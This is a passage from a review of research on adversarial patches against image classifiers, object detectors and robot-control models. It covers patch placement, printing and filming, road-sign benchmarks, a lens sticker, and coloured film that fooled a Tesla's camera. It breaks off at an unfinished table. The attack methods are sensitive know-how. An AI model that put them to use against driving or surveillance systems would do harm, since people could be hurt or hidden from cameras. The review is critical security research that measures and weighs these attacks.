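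Newer models that control robots show the same weakness. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked FastWAM, a model trained both to predict how a scene will change and to choose the robot's movements. Their patch covered about 6.5% of the model's visual input, and they optimised it on six frames at one fixed position. Without a patch, the robot completed 97.65% of its simulated tasks. A patch optimised for any one of the four corners of the external camera's view reduced this to zero. But the upper-left patch had little effect when they moved it unchanged to the other three corners. The robot then completed between 93.50% and 95.00% of its tasks, about as many as with random noise in the same places (93.80% to 97.55%).

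### Salient and unimportant places

A patch might also do more damage on the parts of a picture that matter most to the model. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, tested this on the classifier ResNet-50 with patches that push it towards a chosen label. They used the classifier's gradients to compute a saliency map, which shows how much each part of a picture contributes to its correct label. They trained patches at the most salient spot, the least salient spot or a random one, and tested each kind at all three. The table gives the attack's average success for the 15 target classes in the middle of the ranking by attack success.

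| Training position | Tested at the most salient spot | Tested at random spots | Tested at the least salient spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Least salient | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

Fendley and colleagues conclude that matching a patch's training and test positions matters more than choosing salient ones. The clearest support comes from patches trained at the least salient positions, which succeeded 88.5% of the time there but only 65.3% at random positions. At the most salient positions, however, patches trained at random positions did as well as those trained there.

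They also conclude that an attacker can safely use random positions for both training and testing. That advice is sound for an attacker who cannot control the position, but it understates how much position still matters. Training at random positions reduces a patch's dependence on position, but the randomly trained patches still lost 13 points between the most and the least salient spots. For the 15 hardest target classes, their success rate fell from 42.7% to 23.8%.

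### Distance from the object

A patch can make a detector miss one object but not another, so its distance from each object can matter even if it was trained to work anywhere. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested the effect of distance with a patch made by Lee and Kolter's method, which varies the patch's position during training. They digitally inserted the patch at many positions in one indoor scene and recorded YOLOv3's confidence in detecting a tennis racket. The patch suppressed detection only when its edge was within about 400 pixels of the racket's bounding box. That is just under a third of the image's width if the image was 1,280 pixels wide, the full width of their main camera's images.

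The 400-pixel radius is not a general limit. It comes from one object in one room, and Schack and colleagues note that it depends on the size of the patch, the resolution of the scene and the object. The experiment shows how DPatch's average could stay the same while its effect on individual objects varied widely. Moving a patch from left to right may cause the detector to miss the racket instead of a cup, with little change in mAP.

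Saha and colleagues found that a patch can hide objects from YOLOv2 without touching them. They trained and tested each patch in the same corner, so their results do not show whether it would also work from another corner.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), another study of robot control, tested two patches on five models. It changed only each patch's position, which was either next to the object or at one of three fixed spots on the table. One patch lowered the robot's success rate by 25.75 to 40.75 points more next to the object than at the best of the three table spots. For the other patch, the difference was 24.50 to 44.50 points. Each success rate is based on 400 attempts. However, the position next to the object was the attack's default, so some of the advantage may come from matching the training position rather than from closeness alone.

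### PatchMap and the best of thousands of positions

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, mapped the effect of position in far more detail, though for classifiers rather than detectors. Their benchmark, PatchMap, pastes ten existing patches into 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photographs. The patches are 50, 25 or 10 pixels wide. The positions are two pixels apart on a 112 by 112 grid (12,544 points), and PatchMap records the classifier's label and confidence at each one.

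The benchmark tests about 110 million of the roughly 19 billion possible combinations of 50,000 photographs, ten patches, three sizes and 12,544 positions, although it is described as spatially exhaustive. A complete map would test every position for one photograph, patch and size, so 110 million tests are enough for roughly 9,000 complete maps out of a possible 1.5 million. Leaving out positions where the patch would extend beyond the frame explains only a small part of the gap. The maps may still be dense for the photographs they cover.

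Kimhi and colleagues also propose a way to choose a position without querying the classifier. A separate segmentation model estimates, for each pixel, the probability that it belongs to an object and not to the background. Calling this map *S*, they slide the patch over it and choose the centre

$$(k^*,\ell^*) = \arg\max_{k,\ell}\sum_{(i,j)\in M_{k,\ell}} S_{ij},$$

where *M*ₖ,ℓ is the area the patch covers when its centre is at (*k*, ℓ). The rule thus puts the patch where it covers as much of the object as possible.

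With one 50 by 50 patch on ResNet-50, the attack success rate was 0.39 at random positions and 0.46 with the placement rule tested by Kimhi and colleagues. A "fixed" rule, which used the best of four preset offsets from the centre, reached only 0.32. It is odd that this was worse than random placement, and the paper does not explain why. Kimhi and colleagues report that their rule gains an average of 8 points over random placement, but their results table shows gains of only 2 to 7 points across all the models, patches and sizes it covers. The rule picks effective positions slightly more often than random placement does, but it misses most of them.

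PatchMap's most striking figure is that 84% of images had at least one position where the same 50 by 50 patch caused an error. For another patch the share was 94%. These are maxima over thousands of attempts, and a maximum can be high even when a typical attempt almost always fails. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of working at any one place and a picture offers 100 places that behave independently. The chance that at least one of them works is

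$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

Neighbouring positions give similar results, so the 12,544 grid points count as fewer than 12,544 independent trials. Even about a hundred independent trials, however, would be enough to produce a high maximum.

Finding the best position can take an attacker up to 12,544 queries per picture. The best position also changes from picture to picture, so one sticker cannot be in the right place for all of them. For an attacker who can't search, the random success rate of 0.39 is the better guide. If that rate and the best-position rate of 0.84 describe the same pictures, the patch works on average at about 46% of positions (0.39 / 0.84) in pictures with at least one effective position. Many of those pictures would then need little searching.

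Kimhi and colleagues report no comparison with a plain or random patch of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from covering the object. This matters for their segmentation rule, which covers as much of the object as it can, and for their smallest patches. A 10 by 10 patch had an effective position in 69% of images, even though shrinking it from a 50-pixel pattern had removed most of its detail. Such a patch covers 0.2% of the picture, not the 2% the paper gives. The detector was probably already close to an error on some of those images, and any small square in the right place might have caused it.

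### Plain rectangles in well-chosen places

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) also attacked classifiers, only by covering parts of each picture with up to three plain grey rectangles. It trained an agent to choose the rectangles' positions and shapes using reinforcement learning, a method that makes choices more likely when they earn a higher reward. The reward rose as the classifier lost confidence in the correct label. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 72.8% to zero, with 6.57% of the picture covered on average. The search was long, at 9,659 queries per picture.

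For each patch in their main attack, the agent chooses a texture and which part of it to cut out, as well as a position in the photograph. Yang and colleagues used a separate network to prepare 30 textures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With up to eight patches that each covered 2% of the picture, the attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.3%. It took an average of 983 queries and covered 3.10% of the picture.

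Texture mattered much more when the attacker wanted a particular false label. Plain coloured rectangles produced that label in only 25.9% of pictures, even though they covered 18.45% of the area. Textured patches produced it in 97.6% to 100% of pictures using 3,747 to 15,728 queries, and larger patches needed fewer queries. Yang and colleagues explain that a plain rectangle can remove information from a picture but cannot add evidence for another class. A plain control is therefore more important in a study that counts any error as a success, as PatchMap does, than in a study that requires a chosen label.

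### Searching for position and pattern together

A pattern can work best at the position where the attacker made it, so finding the pattern first and the position afterwards can miss good combinations. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this dependence on position for face recognition in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*. They optimised patches at fixed places on faces, then tried each finished pattern at every allowed position. In the examples they show, the positions that still worked clustered around the original one. Patterns also tended to resemble the nearby facial feature, such as an eye or eyebrow.

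Their attack does not search over pixels. It makes each pattern with the gradients of several surrogate models, which the attacker owns, and searches over three things: the patch's position, the weight given to each surrogate and the size of the optimisation step. A small network takes the face as input and produces a probability for each choice. At each round the attack samples *N* = 5 combinations, makes the five patches, queries the target model with each and updates the network's parameters θ in the direction

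$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid x).$$

Here *x* is the face, *a*ₙ is a sampled combination, π gives its probability, and *R*ₙ is its reward, which is 1 minus the target model's confidence in the person's true identity. Combinations with high rewards become more likely in the next round.

Wei and colleagues compared this with attacks that change only the position or only the pattern, using three face recognition models as targets. Each cell gives the share of faces that the target model misidentified and the average number of queries.

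| What the attack searches | FaceNet | ArcFace50 | CosFace50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a ready-made sticker | 48.82%, 408 | 35.39%, 504 | 42.93%, 514 |
| Pixels at a fixed position, by gradient estimation | 65.79%, 1,972 | 41.58%, 2,161 | 43.47%, 2,434 |
| Position and pixels in turn, by gradient estimation | 76.82%, 1,105 | 61.59%, 1,475 | 55.14%, 2,117 |
| Position and texture, by Yang and colleagues' method | 94.54%, 1,204 | 65.44%, 1,566 | 61.43%, 1,632 |
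| Position and surrogate settings together | 96.65%, 11 | 72.09%, 27 | 62.50%, 23 |

Comparing the second and third rows gives the closest measure of what position adds, because both attacks estimate gradients from queries. Letting the patch move raised success by 11 to 20 points and reduced the number of queries. Wei and colleagues' own method beat that of Yang and colleagues by only 1 to 7 points but needed far fewer queries.

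Most of that reduction in queries probably comes from the surrogates. Patches made with the surrogates' gradients at a fixed position, without any queries, already succeeded on 56.5% to 58.5% of faces. Eleven queries are only about two rounds of five, which gives the network little time to learn, so on FaceNet the attack often succeeded after a few tries with patterns that were already strong. The averages also exclude queries from failed attacks.

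The patches tolerated small shifts better than Pavlitskaya and colleagues' fixed patch. On FaceNet, the success rate was still 96.65% after a two-pixel shift, but fell to 90.59% after three pixels and 79.24% after five. Wei and colleagues smooth their patterns before printing because a pattern optimised pixel by pixel is sensitive to its exact position, which fits the idea that fine detail makes a patch less tolerant of shifts.

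In their one test on a detector, they attacked NanoDet, which is small enough to run on a phone, using YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 as surrogates. The patches were 30 by 15 pixels and had to lie inside a traffic sign's box. NanoDet gave the sign a wrong class in 68.57% of cases, after 36 queries on average. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong class, the attack succeeded in 45.62% of cases, after 45 queries. In the examples they show, the detector still found the sign but misclassified it. They did not repeat this test with the patch in a fixed position, so, as with PatchBandit, the gain from moving the patch on a detector remains unmeasured.

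*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), which attacks detectors, instead alternates between adjusting the region the patch covers and adjusting its texture, with the other held fixed. The stated reason is that changing both at once can make the optimisation unstable. Wei and colleagues object that a finished pattern works only near its own position, so each step can move the patch only a short way, and the patch may never reach a better position across the image. The third and fifth rows of their table are consistent with this objection, although the two methods also differ in their use of surrogates.

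*Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (2023) criticises location searches for returning only individual positions, and models a distribution of locations instead. An attacker who cannot place a patch with pixel accuracy would find a region that works more useful than a single best point.

Defenders who train a model on attacked images also have the problem of finding effective patch locations. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) searches for a location for each image separately, because most earlier work had used random or fixed ones. This takes much more computation for detectors, since an image with ten objects may need ten searches. *PBCAT* avoids the search by placing a patch at random inside each object's box, dividing it into small squares and keeping the half where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels. This needs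 only one forward and one backward pass. Random placement also keeps the detector from learning to locate the box from the patch, which it could do if the patch were always at the same point in the box.

### When position matters

Position matters little for a patch trained at many positions to disrupt the whole scene. Moving it away from one object often brings it closer to another, so the average damage stays roughly the same even though different objects disappear. DPatch tested this case with random placement. Training at many positions is necessary, since Pavlitskaya and colleagues' centre patch was also meant to suppress every object but failed once it was moved.

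Position matters a great deal for a small patch aimed at one object. The patch can fail if it is too far from that object or covers the wrong part of it, and detection errors elsewhere in the image do not help the attacker. The attacker therefore has to control where the patch sits relative to the object, which is easier with a sticker on a traffic sign than with a poster that pedestrians walk past.

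## What changes when the patch is printed and filmed?

Printing shifts the patch's colours, sun and shade change its contrast, and the camera's lens and any movement blur its detail. The patch also looks smaller from a distance and narrower from the side, and it can crease on cloth or be partly hidden by a hand. Attackers prepare for these changes by optimising the patch over simulated versions of them, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), but the patch can still lose much of its effect. On road signs, small patches succeeded about half as often in a realistic test as in a simple one.

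### Printable colours and visible detail

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, set out to hide people from YOLOv2 with a cardboard square, about 40 cm wide, that they hold in front of their bodies. They optimised the pattern by minimising

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}, \qquad L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{p \in P}\, \min_{c \in C} |p - c|.$$

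*L*_obj is the highest object score in the picture, and *L*_tv is the total variation, which keeps the pattern smooth. *L*_nps, the non-printability score, measures how far each pixel *p* of the patch is from the nearest colour in *C*, a set of colours that a printer can produce. Thys and colleagues chose the weights α and β by trial.

Smoothness matters because a camera records far less detail than the attacker's file contains. A flat patch of width *W* that faces the camera from a distance *Z* has a width in pixels of

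$$w = \frac{N\,W}{2Z\tan(\varphi/2)},$$

where *N* is the width of the picture in pixels and φ is the camera's horizontal field of view. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view and no lens distortion, and takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide, as in one of the driving datasets that Cao and colleagues used. The patch is 40 cm wide and near the centre of the view, and the detector shrinks each picture to 416 pixels across before processing it.

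| Distance | Patch width in the camera's picture | Patch width after shrinking | Patch area after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 333 pixels | 72 pixels | about 5,190 pixels |
| 5 m | 133 | 29 | 830 |
| 10 m | 67 | 14 | 208 |
| 20 m | 33 | 7 | 52 |
| 40 m | 17 | 4 | 13 |

At 10 metres, each pixel that reaches the detector covers 2.8 cm of the patch, so black and white stripes narrower than that blend into grey. A detector that processed the picture at full resolution would receive a patch more than four times as many pixels wide. Movement also blurs the pattern. A person walking across the view at 1.5 metres per second moves 3 cm, or about one pixel, during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second. Turning the patch 60 degrees away from the camera halves its width in the image.

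Aerial cameras make the problem worse. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes tests of printed patches placed on vehicle roofs or around vehicles, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up in sun and shade. From 60 metres, the example camera would record a 40 cm patch at 11 pixels across, and the patch would be only about two pixels across in the image the detector receives. An attacker would need a much larger patch unless the camera had a narrower field of view.

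### A webcam, a cardboard square and a T-shirt

Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and filmed it in natural light with a webcam while YOLOv3 ran live. The patch hid objects it did not touch, even moving ones, as long as the patch itself stayed still. It had less influence on distant objects. Lee and Kolter had to enlarge the patch to hide distant objects at the sides of the view, and it still failed on objects that YOLOv3 detected with enough confidence.

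Lee and Kolter trained the patch at 80 to 120 pixels across in 416-pixel pictures. With the example camera, a 40 cm patch appears that large only at 1.2 to 1.8 metres. A poster meant to disrupt a whole street from 10 metres away would have to be over 2 metres wide to appear as large. Lee and Kolter provide pictures and a video of the webcam test but no success rate, so the test shows that a printed patch can work at a distance from its targets but doesn't show that it usually does.

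The patch that Thys and colleagues made only has to hide the person holding it, which is easier. They first pasted it digitally into photographs of pedestrians, randomly varying its size, angle, brightness and contrast. At the confidence cut-off they chose, YOLOv2 still found 26.46% of the people, compared with 87.14% when the patch was random noise. They then filmed people holding a printed copy and reported that it worked "quite well", but again gave no rate.

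Placement on the body mattered in both tests. During training, the patch was always at the centre of the person's bounding box, roughly over the torso. When it failed in the photographs, it was usually off-centre, and people holding the printed version had to keep it in the right place. This fits what Pavlitskaya and colleagues later found when they moved a patch away from its training position.

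In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured success rates for printed patches by attaching posters to three people's T-shirts and filming them, again with YOLOv2 as the target. They compared the patch of Thys and colleagues with several others, including their own DePatch and AdvTexture, a repeating pattern designed for clothes. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector produced no correct box for the person.

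| Condition | Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | DePatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m away | 12.0% | 56.5% | 70.4% |
| 3 m away | 59.3% | 81.5% | 89.8% |
| 4.5 m away | 0.0% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| One hand over the poster | 2.1% | 70.4% | 95.8% |
| Both hands over the poster | 0.0% | 29.2% | 81.3% |
| Outdoors | 25.0% | 36.1% | 56.8% |

All the patches worked best at 3 metres, so a closer camera does not always help the attacker. This may be because the training photographs mostly show whole pedestrians, while a camera 1.5 metres away may capture only part of the body.

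Cheng and colleagues blame the older patches' fragility on what they call self-coupling. An ordinary optimiser adjusts the whole pattern at once, so each part comes to depend on the others, and damage to one part can disable the rest. To prevent this, they divide the patch into a grid at each iteration and erase some of the squares at random, exposing the photograph underneath, so that the remaining squares have to lower the detector's score on their own. They also shift the grid at random so that the same group of pixels isn't always kept together. During training, the grid becomes finer, from 2 by 2 squares to 6 by 6, and for each grid size the share of erased squares rises from 20% to 50%.

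Digital tests support the explanation. With random transformations and no masking, YOLOv2 scored 32.87 AP for people against the patch from Thys and colleagues. Masking a tenth of the patch raised AP to 51.47, and masking three tenths raised it to 74.72. The corresponding figures for DePatch were 20.06, 22.35 and 45.90.

Cheng and colleagues also bent the pattern during training to imitate how cloth stretches and folds. When they covered whole garments with a repeating version of DePatch, it succeeded in every frame at 1.5 and 3 metres and in 86% of frames at 4.5 metres. It succeeded in 96% of frames filmed from all around the wearer, but in only 69% of frames filmed outdoors.

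These rates probably overstate how often the detector missed the wearers. A frame counts as a success even if the detector finds the person but draws the box badly, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that DePatch sometimes causes this. They took 36 frames from each video of each person. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so the 108 images in a condition are weak evidence of how the patch would work on people other than these three.

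### Filming from another angle

A flat patch on a solid object goes out of view as the camera moves around it. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues measured this on a car in an underground car park. They displayed patches on flat screens attached to the car and filmed it with a phone from 4 metres away. A frame counted as a success if YOLOv2 reported no car. With one screen on the back, patches made with the best of three loss functions succeeded in 43.42% of frames. Adding a second screen on the left side raised this to 74%.

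The researchers then divided the camera's path into sections and showed a different patch in each, optimised for that range of angles. Switching patches mostly lowered the success rate. From the left side, a single patch succeeded in 90% of frames, while two patches succeeded in at most 12%. Over a 45-degree range at the back, the best result rose from 74% with one patch to 81% with two, then fell to 64% with three and 52% with four. More sections leave fewer training frames for each patch, which may explain the decline.

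Combining the best settings for the side and the back gave 80% over a quarter circle. That figure is somewhat optimistic because Hoory and colleagues picked the settings from earlier results on the same car. They also switched the patches by hand, whereas a real attacker would need a sensor to track the camera. The results tables don't include a rate for blank screens, which also cover part of the car.

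Some of the successes were harmless mistakes, such as labeling the car a truck. Hoory and colleagues therefore made new patches to prevent any vehicle label, and these succeeded in 72% of frames.

### Light and pose on real road signs

Road signs allow much larger tests because they are flat and come in standard sizes. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) took 14,651 signs from street photographs and worked out how a sticker would look on each one. The software traces a sign's outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it and locates reference points, usually four, which determine how to stretch and tilt a flat patch to match the sign's pose.

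The benchmark then adjusts the patch *P* to the light in the photograph:

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta.$$

β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. If the two percentiles on a shaded sign are 0.1 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, a white patch pixel drops from 1 to 0.5, a black one rises from 0 to 0.1, and the patch keeps 40% of its contrast. To check the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs, one of each shape and size, in four scenes with different lighting. They photographed each sign with and without a patch in every scene, which gave 44 pairs of photographs. The simulated colours differed from the photographed ones by a root mean square of 0.11.

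For comparison, they built a simpler test, of a kind common in earlier work, that pastes one drawn image of each type of sign onto random backgrounds, rotated by up to 15 degrees. The table shows results for the simple test and then the realistic one, measured as how often a patch made a detector miss or misclassify a sign it had previously detected. YOLOF is another convolutional detector.

| Patch size | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
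|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 inches | 73.1%, 39.2% | 88.6%, 38.9% | 56.9%, 28.0% |
| 10 by 20 inches | 88.3%, 56.1% | 91.1%, 52.8% | 72.6%, 38.4% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 99.6%, 82.0% | 100.0%, 86.1% | 96.4%, 83.5% |

The simple test overstated the smallest patch's success by 29 to 50 points, but the largest patch's by only 13 to 18. The gaps of up to 50 to 60 points that Hingun and colleagues cite appear only for detectors they had trained on attacked pictures.

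Lighting explains a good part of the difference. Leaving out the lighting step raised the attack success rate by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 points on Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect. In the simple test, the attacker can also make and test a patch on the same drawn sign, whereas a patch in the realistic test has to work on many real signs that differ in wear, size and surroundings.

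The results above group the signs into 11 shapes and sizes. In a version with 100 sign classes, the smallest patch raised the share of signs that the detectors missed or misclassified by 11 to 18 percentage points, for example from 4.3% to 15.4% on Faster R-CNN. Adding random colour changes or noise while making the patch hardly helped the attacker, and Faster R-CNN's figure stayed between 15.4% and 16.1%. The largest patches raised it to 50%.

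Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches pose a smaller threat than people had believed. That is fair for a 10-inch sticker, but their largest patches remained effective. Each attack used the detector's gradients, which favours the attacker. The patches were also never printed, so a real sticker might do worse.

### A sticker on the lens

An attacker can avoid having to place a patch in the scene by putting it on the camera. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2021) made a transparent sticker, about 15 by 8 mm, that covers the lens and hides stop signs from the detector. It affects the same parts of every picture, wherever the sign is. The attacker doesn't need to touch the sign but does need access to the camera, perhaps before the buyer receives it.

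Nobody could align a pattern on a lens with pixel accuracy, so Zolfi and colleagues used eight blurred, coloured ovals and optimised their positions, sizes, shapes and colours. Where an oval has colour γ and opacity α, a pixel *x* of the scene becomes

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\gamma.$$

They limited α to 0.4. The loss lowers the detector's confidence in stop signs while penalising changes to its confidence in other objects.

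In digital tests on YOLOv5, the sticker lowered average precision (AP) for stop signs from 95.17 to 52.70. AP for other objects fell from 100 to 82.69. The physical test used a printed sticker on a webcam, which filmed a computer screen showing driving videos. The detector missed 42.27% of the stop signs it had found without the sticker, and 21.54% of the other objects.

The two figures of about 42 measure different things, a fall in average precision and a share of missed signs, so their similarity doesn't show that the attack stayed as strong after printing. A sticker with randomly chosen ovals made the detector miss 20.57% of stop signs, so optimisation accounts for only about half of the physical effect. Filming a screen also leaves out glare and sunlight, which could change the sticker's colours on a real car.

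### Missed frames and commercial systems

Most of these tests count frames, but a vehicle acts on a sequence of them. If a detector misses a car in 80% of frames, a video at 20 frames per second still gives it four detections per second on average. If each miss were independent, the chance of missing the car for a whole second would be

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012,$$

or about 1%. Real misses are not independent, because a patch that fails at one angle will probably fail again in the next frame. The same 80% could therefore come from one long gap, which is dangerous, or from many short ones. Tracking software, which links boxes from frame to frame, can often bridge a short gap.

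Patch training usually uses images about 600 pixels wide, but driving cameras produce images at least twice as wide, in which pedestrians fill a smaller share of the frame. To make patches work better at that resolution, Cao and colleagues add wide borders to half of their training images, so that people keep their size in pixels but take up less of the image. They count a person as hidden only if no detection box touches that person.

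This and a new loss raised the attack's success rate on driving pictures. Patches made on six YOLO models and Faster R-CNN fully hid at least one person in 45% to 59% of pictures, depending on the model, compared with 36% to 51% for the earlier method on which the attack was based. These figures are averages over seven driving datasets. The tests used digital patches and scored each picture separately, so they do not show whether a pedestrian would stay hidden long enough to cause a collision.

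*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Zolfi and colleagues put coloured film over the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With cyan film, the car displayed a red traffic light as green, and with red film, it failed to detect a stop sign. Because they used plain film rather than their optimised sticker, the demonstration shows that the camera had little protection against a colour filter, but it doesn't test adversarial patterns.

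Later attacks on commercial sign recognition have succeeded much less often than the academic results suggested. A likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign and its location once they detect it. To hide a stop sign, an attacker then has to keep the detector from recognizing it in every frame until the car has passed. If frames are independent, even a patch that works in 95% of them would hide the sign for 60 frames in a row only about 5% of the time.

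The optimised lens sticker might fail against a system that remembers the signs it has detected, since in most scenes the detector did find the stop sign, though very late. A late detection would still leave the car little time to brake. This memory could also help an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that is not there, because the system might store the false sign after only a few fooled frames.

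## How readily do people notice a patch?

People who are asked to look for altered images spot ordinary optimised patches about nine times in ten. Security guards and drivers get no such warning, so this figure is little evidence of how often they would notice a patch in practice. Studies of natural-looking patches also use similar names for different measures, and their scores depend heavily on the pictures and the wording of the question.

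### Why optimised patches look odd

An attacker who can alter a whole image can change each pixel by only a few brightness levels. A patch covers a small area, so it must change each pixel much more to have the same effect, as Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Diffusion to Confusion*. Suppose a detector simply added up all the pixel changes with equal weight. In a 416 by 416 picture, a 120 by 120 patch covers a twelfth of the area, so it would need changes of about 96 levels to match a change of 8 levels everywhere. A 40 by 40 patch would need about 865 levels, but a pixel has only 256. Real detectors are more complicated, but the attacker still has good reason to use the full range of colours. Where the loss responds almost linearly to a pixel's value, the best value lies at one end of the range, which favours pure black, white and saturated colours.

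Faint changes also tend to disappear when they are printed and photographed. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, fooled a classifier with changes of at most 16 of 255 levels when they fed it image files directly. The same method needed a limit of 128 levels to make a printed wood texture pass for a street sign, and it failed even at that limit on a printed logo for a jersey.

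Basic attacks such as DPatch and Lee and Kolter's optimise only the detector's loss, so they do not reward a pleasant or familiar appearance. Thys and colleagues added terms for printable colours and smoothness, but a smooth, printable pattern can still look unlike anything familiar. In *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) attribute the vivid, bizarre colours of earlier patches to this neglect of appearance. Starting from an image generator does not fully solve the problem. Lapid and colleagues found that their generator's patches often became abstract during optimisation, so they added a term that rewards resemblance to a chosen kind of object.

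High contrast also attracts human attention. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, point to bottom-up attention, which is drawn automatically to anything that stands out from its surroundings. By this account, people are most likely to notice the strong patterns that survive printing.

### Unnatural, noticed, recognised, acted on

People may call a pattern unnatural when a researcher asks about it, yet walk past it in the street without noticing it. Those who notice it may take it for a design, a sticker or dirt rather than an attack on a camera. Someone who recognises the attack still has to decide whether to remove the patch, report it or take over the driving.

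Most studies measure only whether a pattern looks natural. A few test whether people can recognise an altered image, and two studies of driver assistance test whether people would act. Nobody seems to have tested whether guards, drivers or passers-by notice an adversarial patch unprompted, at least in the machine-learning literature. To test this, researchers would give people another task, such as counting visitors, and ask only afterwards whether they had seen anything unusual. They would also need to compare the patch with an ordinary printed shirt or poster, since people may remember any bold pattern.

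Many papers that call an attack inconspicuous do not test it on people. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews 48 physical attacks, 20 of them from papers stressing that the attack was natural or stealthy. Eleven of those 20 papers contained no experiment to support this. Only five tested it on people, and their methods differed widely.

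### Ratings and gaze in the PAN study

To compare attacks under the same conditions, Li and colleagues built a dataset called PAN (Physical Attack Naturalness). It contains 2,688 images of vehicles from CARLA, a driving simulator. Each vehicle has one of five adversarial textures, an ordinary painted design or no added pattern. Each of these seven versions appears in 384 views, covering every combination of two backgrounds, two light levels, eight pitch angles, four yaw angles and three distances. The adversarial textures are vehicle camouflage rather than small patches, but they are made with similar optimisation methods and have the same problem of looking odd.

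The 126 participants came from a university campus and were 22 years old on average. Each looked at 320 images for 2.5 seconds apiece while an eye tracker recorded their gaze about 60 times a second. After each image they rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Each image received 15 ratings, of which at least 10 remained after quality checks.

Participants gave vehicles with no added pattern an average rating of 3.93, compared with 2.77 for MeshAdv, the attack they rated most natural. Even the clean vehicles scored a full point below the maximum, so participants may have marked down the simulator's graphics as well as the textures.

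In PAN, MeshAdv ranked as more natural than DAS, which contradicts an earlier ranking by Wang and colleagues, who developed DAS. They asked 106 people on a crowdsourcing site to score simulated cars from 1 to 10. DAS got 60.4%, MeshAdv 43.4%, and two other attacks about 40%. The paper describes 60.4% as the share of participants who found DAS natural, but with a ten-point scale it is more likely an average score. Three researchers worked on both studies, and both used CARLA, so the reversal suggests that a naturalness ranking can change with the views and the raters.

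In PAN, participants found vehicles more natural from farther away, in brighter light, at a pitch angle of 0 degrees and at a yaw angle of 90 degrees. The background made no significant difference. Changing the viewing conditions raised naturalness by up to 34.73%. For comparison, MeshAdv's average naturalness would have to rise by 42% to match that of the clean vehicles.

Participants rated the texture from *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* as more natural overall than the one from Duan and colleagues, but the order reversed at 10 metres and at two of the four yaw angles. A researcher who tests only one view could therefore find either attack more natural. Li and colleagues recommend reporting ratings under several conditions.

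The picture an attacker builds the texture from made a smaller difference. Replacing a bird, a cartoon character or a smiling face with a cat raised the ratings of three attacks by 5% to 8%. A further survey supported the idea that ratings depend on how well the picture's subject suits a vehicle.

In the eye-tracking data, participants rated images as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or fell more on the vehicle. An odd texture may well hold the gaze, but distance could also explain part of the link. A nearby vehicle fills more of the picture, which raises the measure of gaze on the vehicle, and participants rated nearby vehicles as less natural anyway. DAS, which was designed to escape human attention, produced no distinctive gaze pattern compared with the other attacks. Participants were also looking at each image to judge it, so their gaze does not show what would distract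 someone driving.

### Can a formula replace the raters?

Human surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a computed measure instead. The simplest is the size of the pixel changes, which Panebianco and colleagues consider a poor guide to what people see. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021) uses saliency maps, which predict where people will look, and also includes a human survey.

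Li and colleagues compared several image-quality formulas with their participants' ratings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best existing formula, which compares the structure of two images, reached 0.46. A neural network they trained on the ratings and gaze data reached 0.75 on the simulated images, but only 0.43 on 504 photographs of real scenes. None of these measures is accurate enough to replace people, particularly outside a simulator.

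### Smaller surveys of naturalness

Most surveys that ask people about patches are small and compare a new attack with older ones. Duan and colleagues recruited 130 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, showed them altered photographs one at a time in random order, and asked whether each was natural and realistic. They collected 1,953 answers. Lapid and colleagues asked 40 people to rate nine patches from 1 to 7, and Lin and colleagues asked 114 people to label patches natural or unnatural.

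In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), Irshad, Lee and colleagues surveyed 32 people, 17 of whom had a background in computer vision, about road signs with simulated cracks, rust and dirt that make a classifier misread them. Participants rated ten groups of images from 1 to 5, each containing a real sign and three altered ones. The methods were hidden, and there was no time limit.

| Study | Measure | Older attack | The study's own attack | Real image |
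|---|---|---|---|---|
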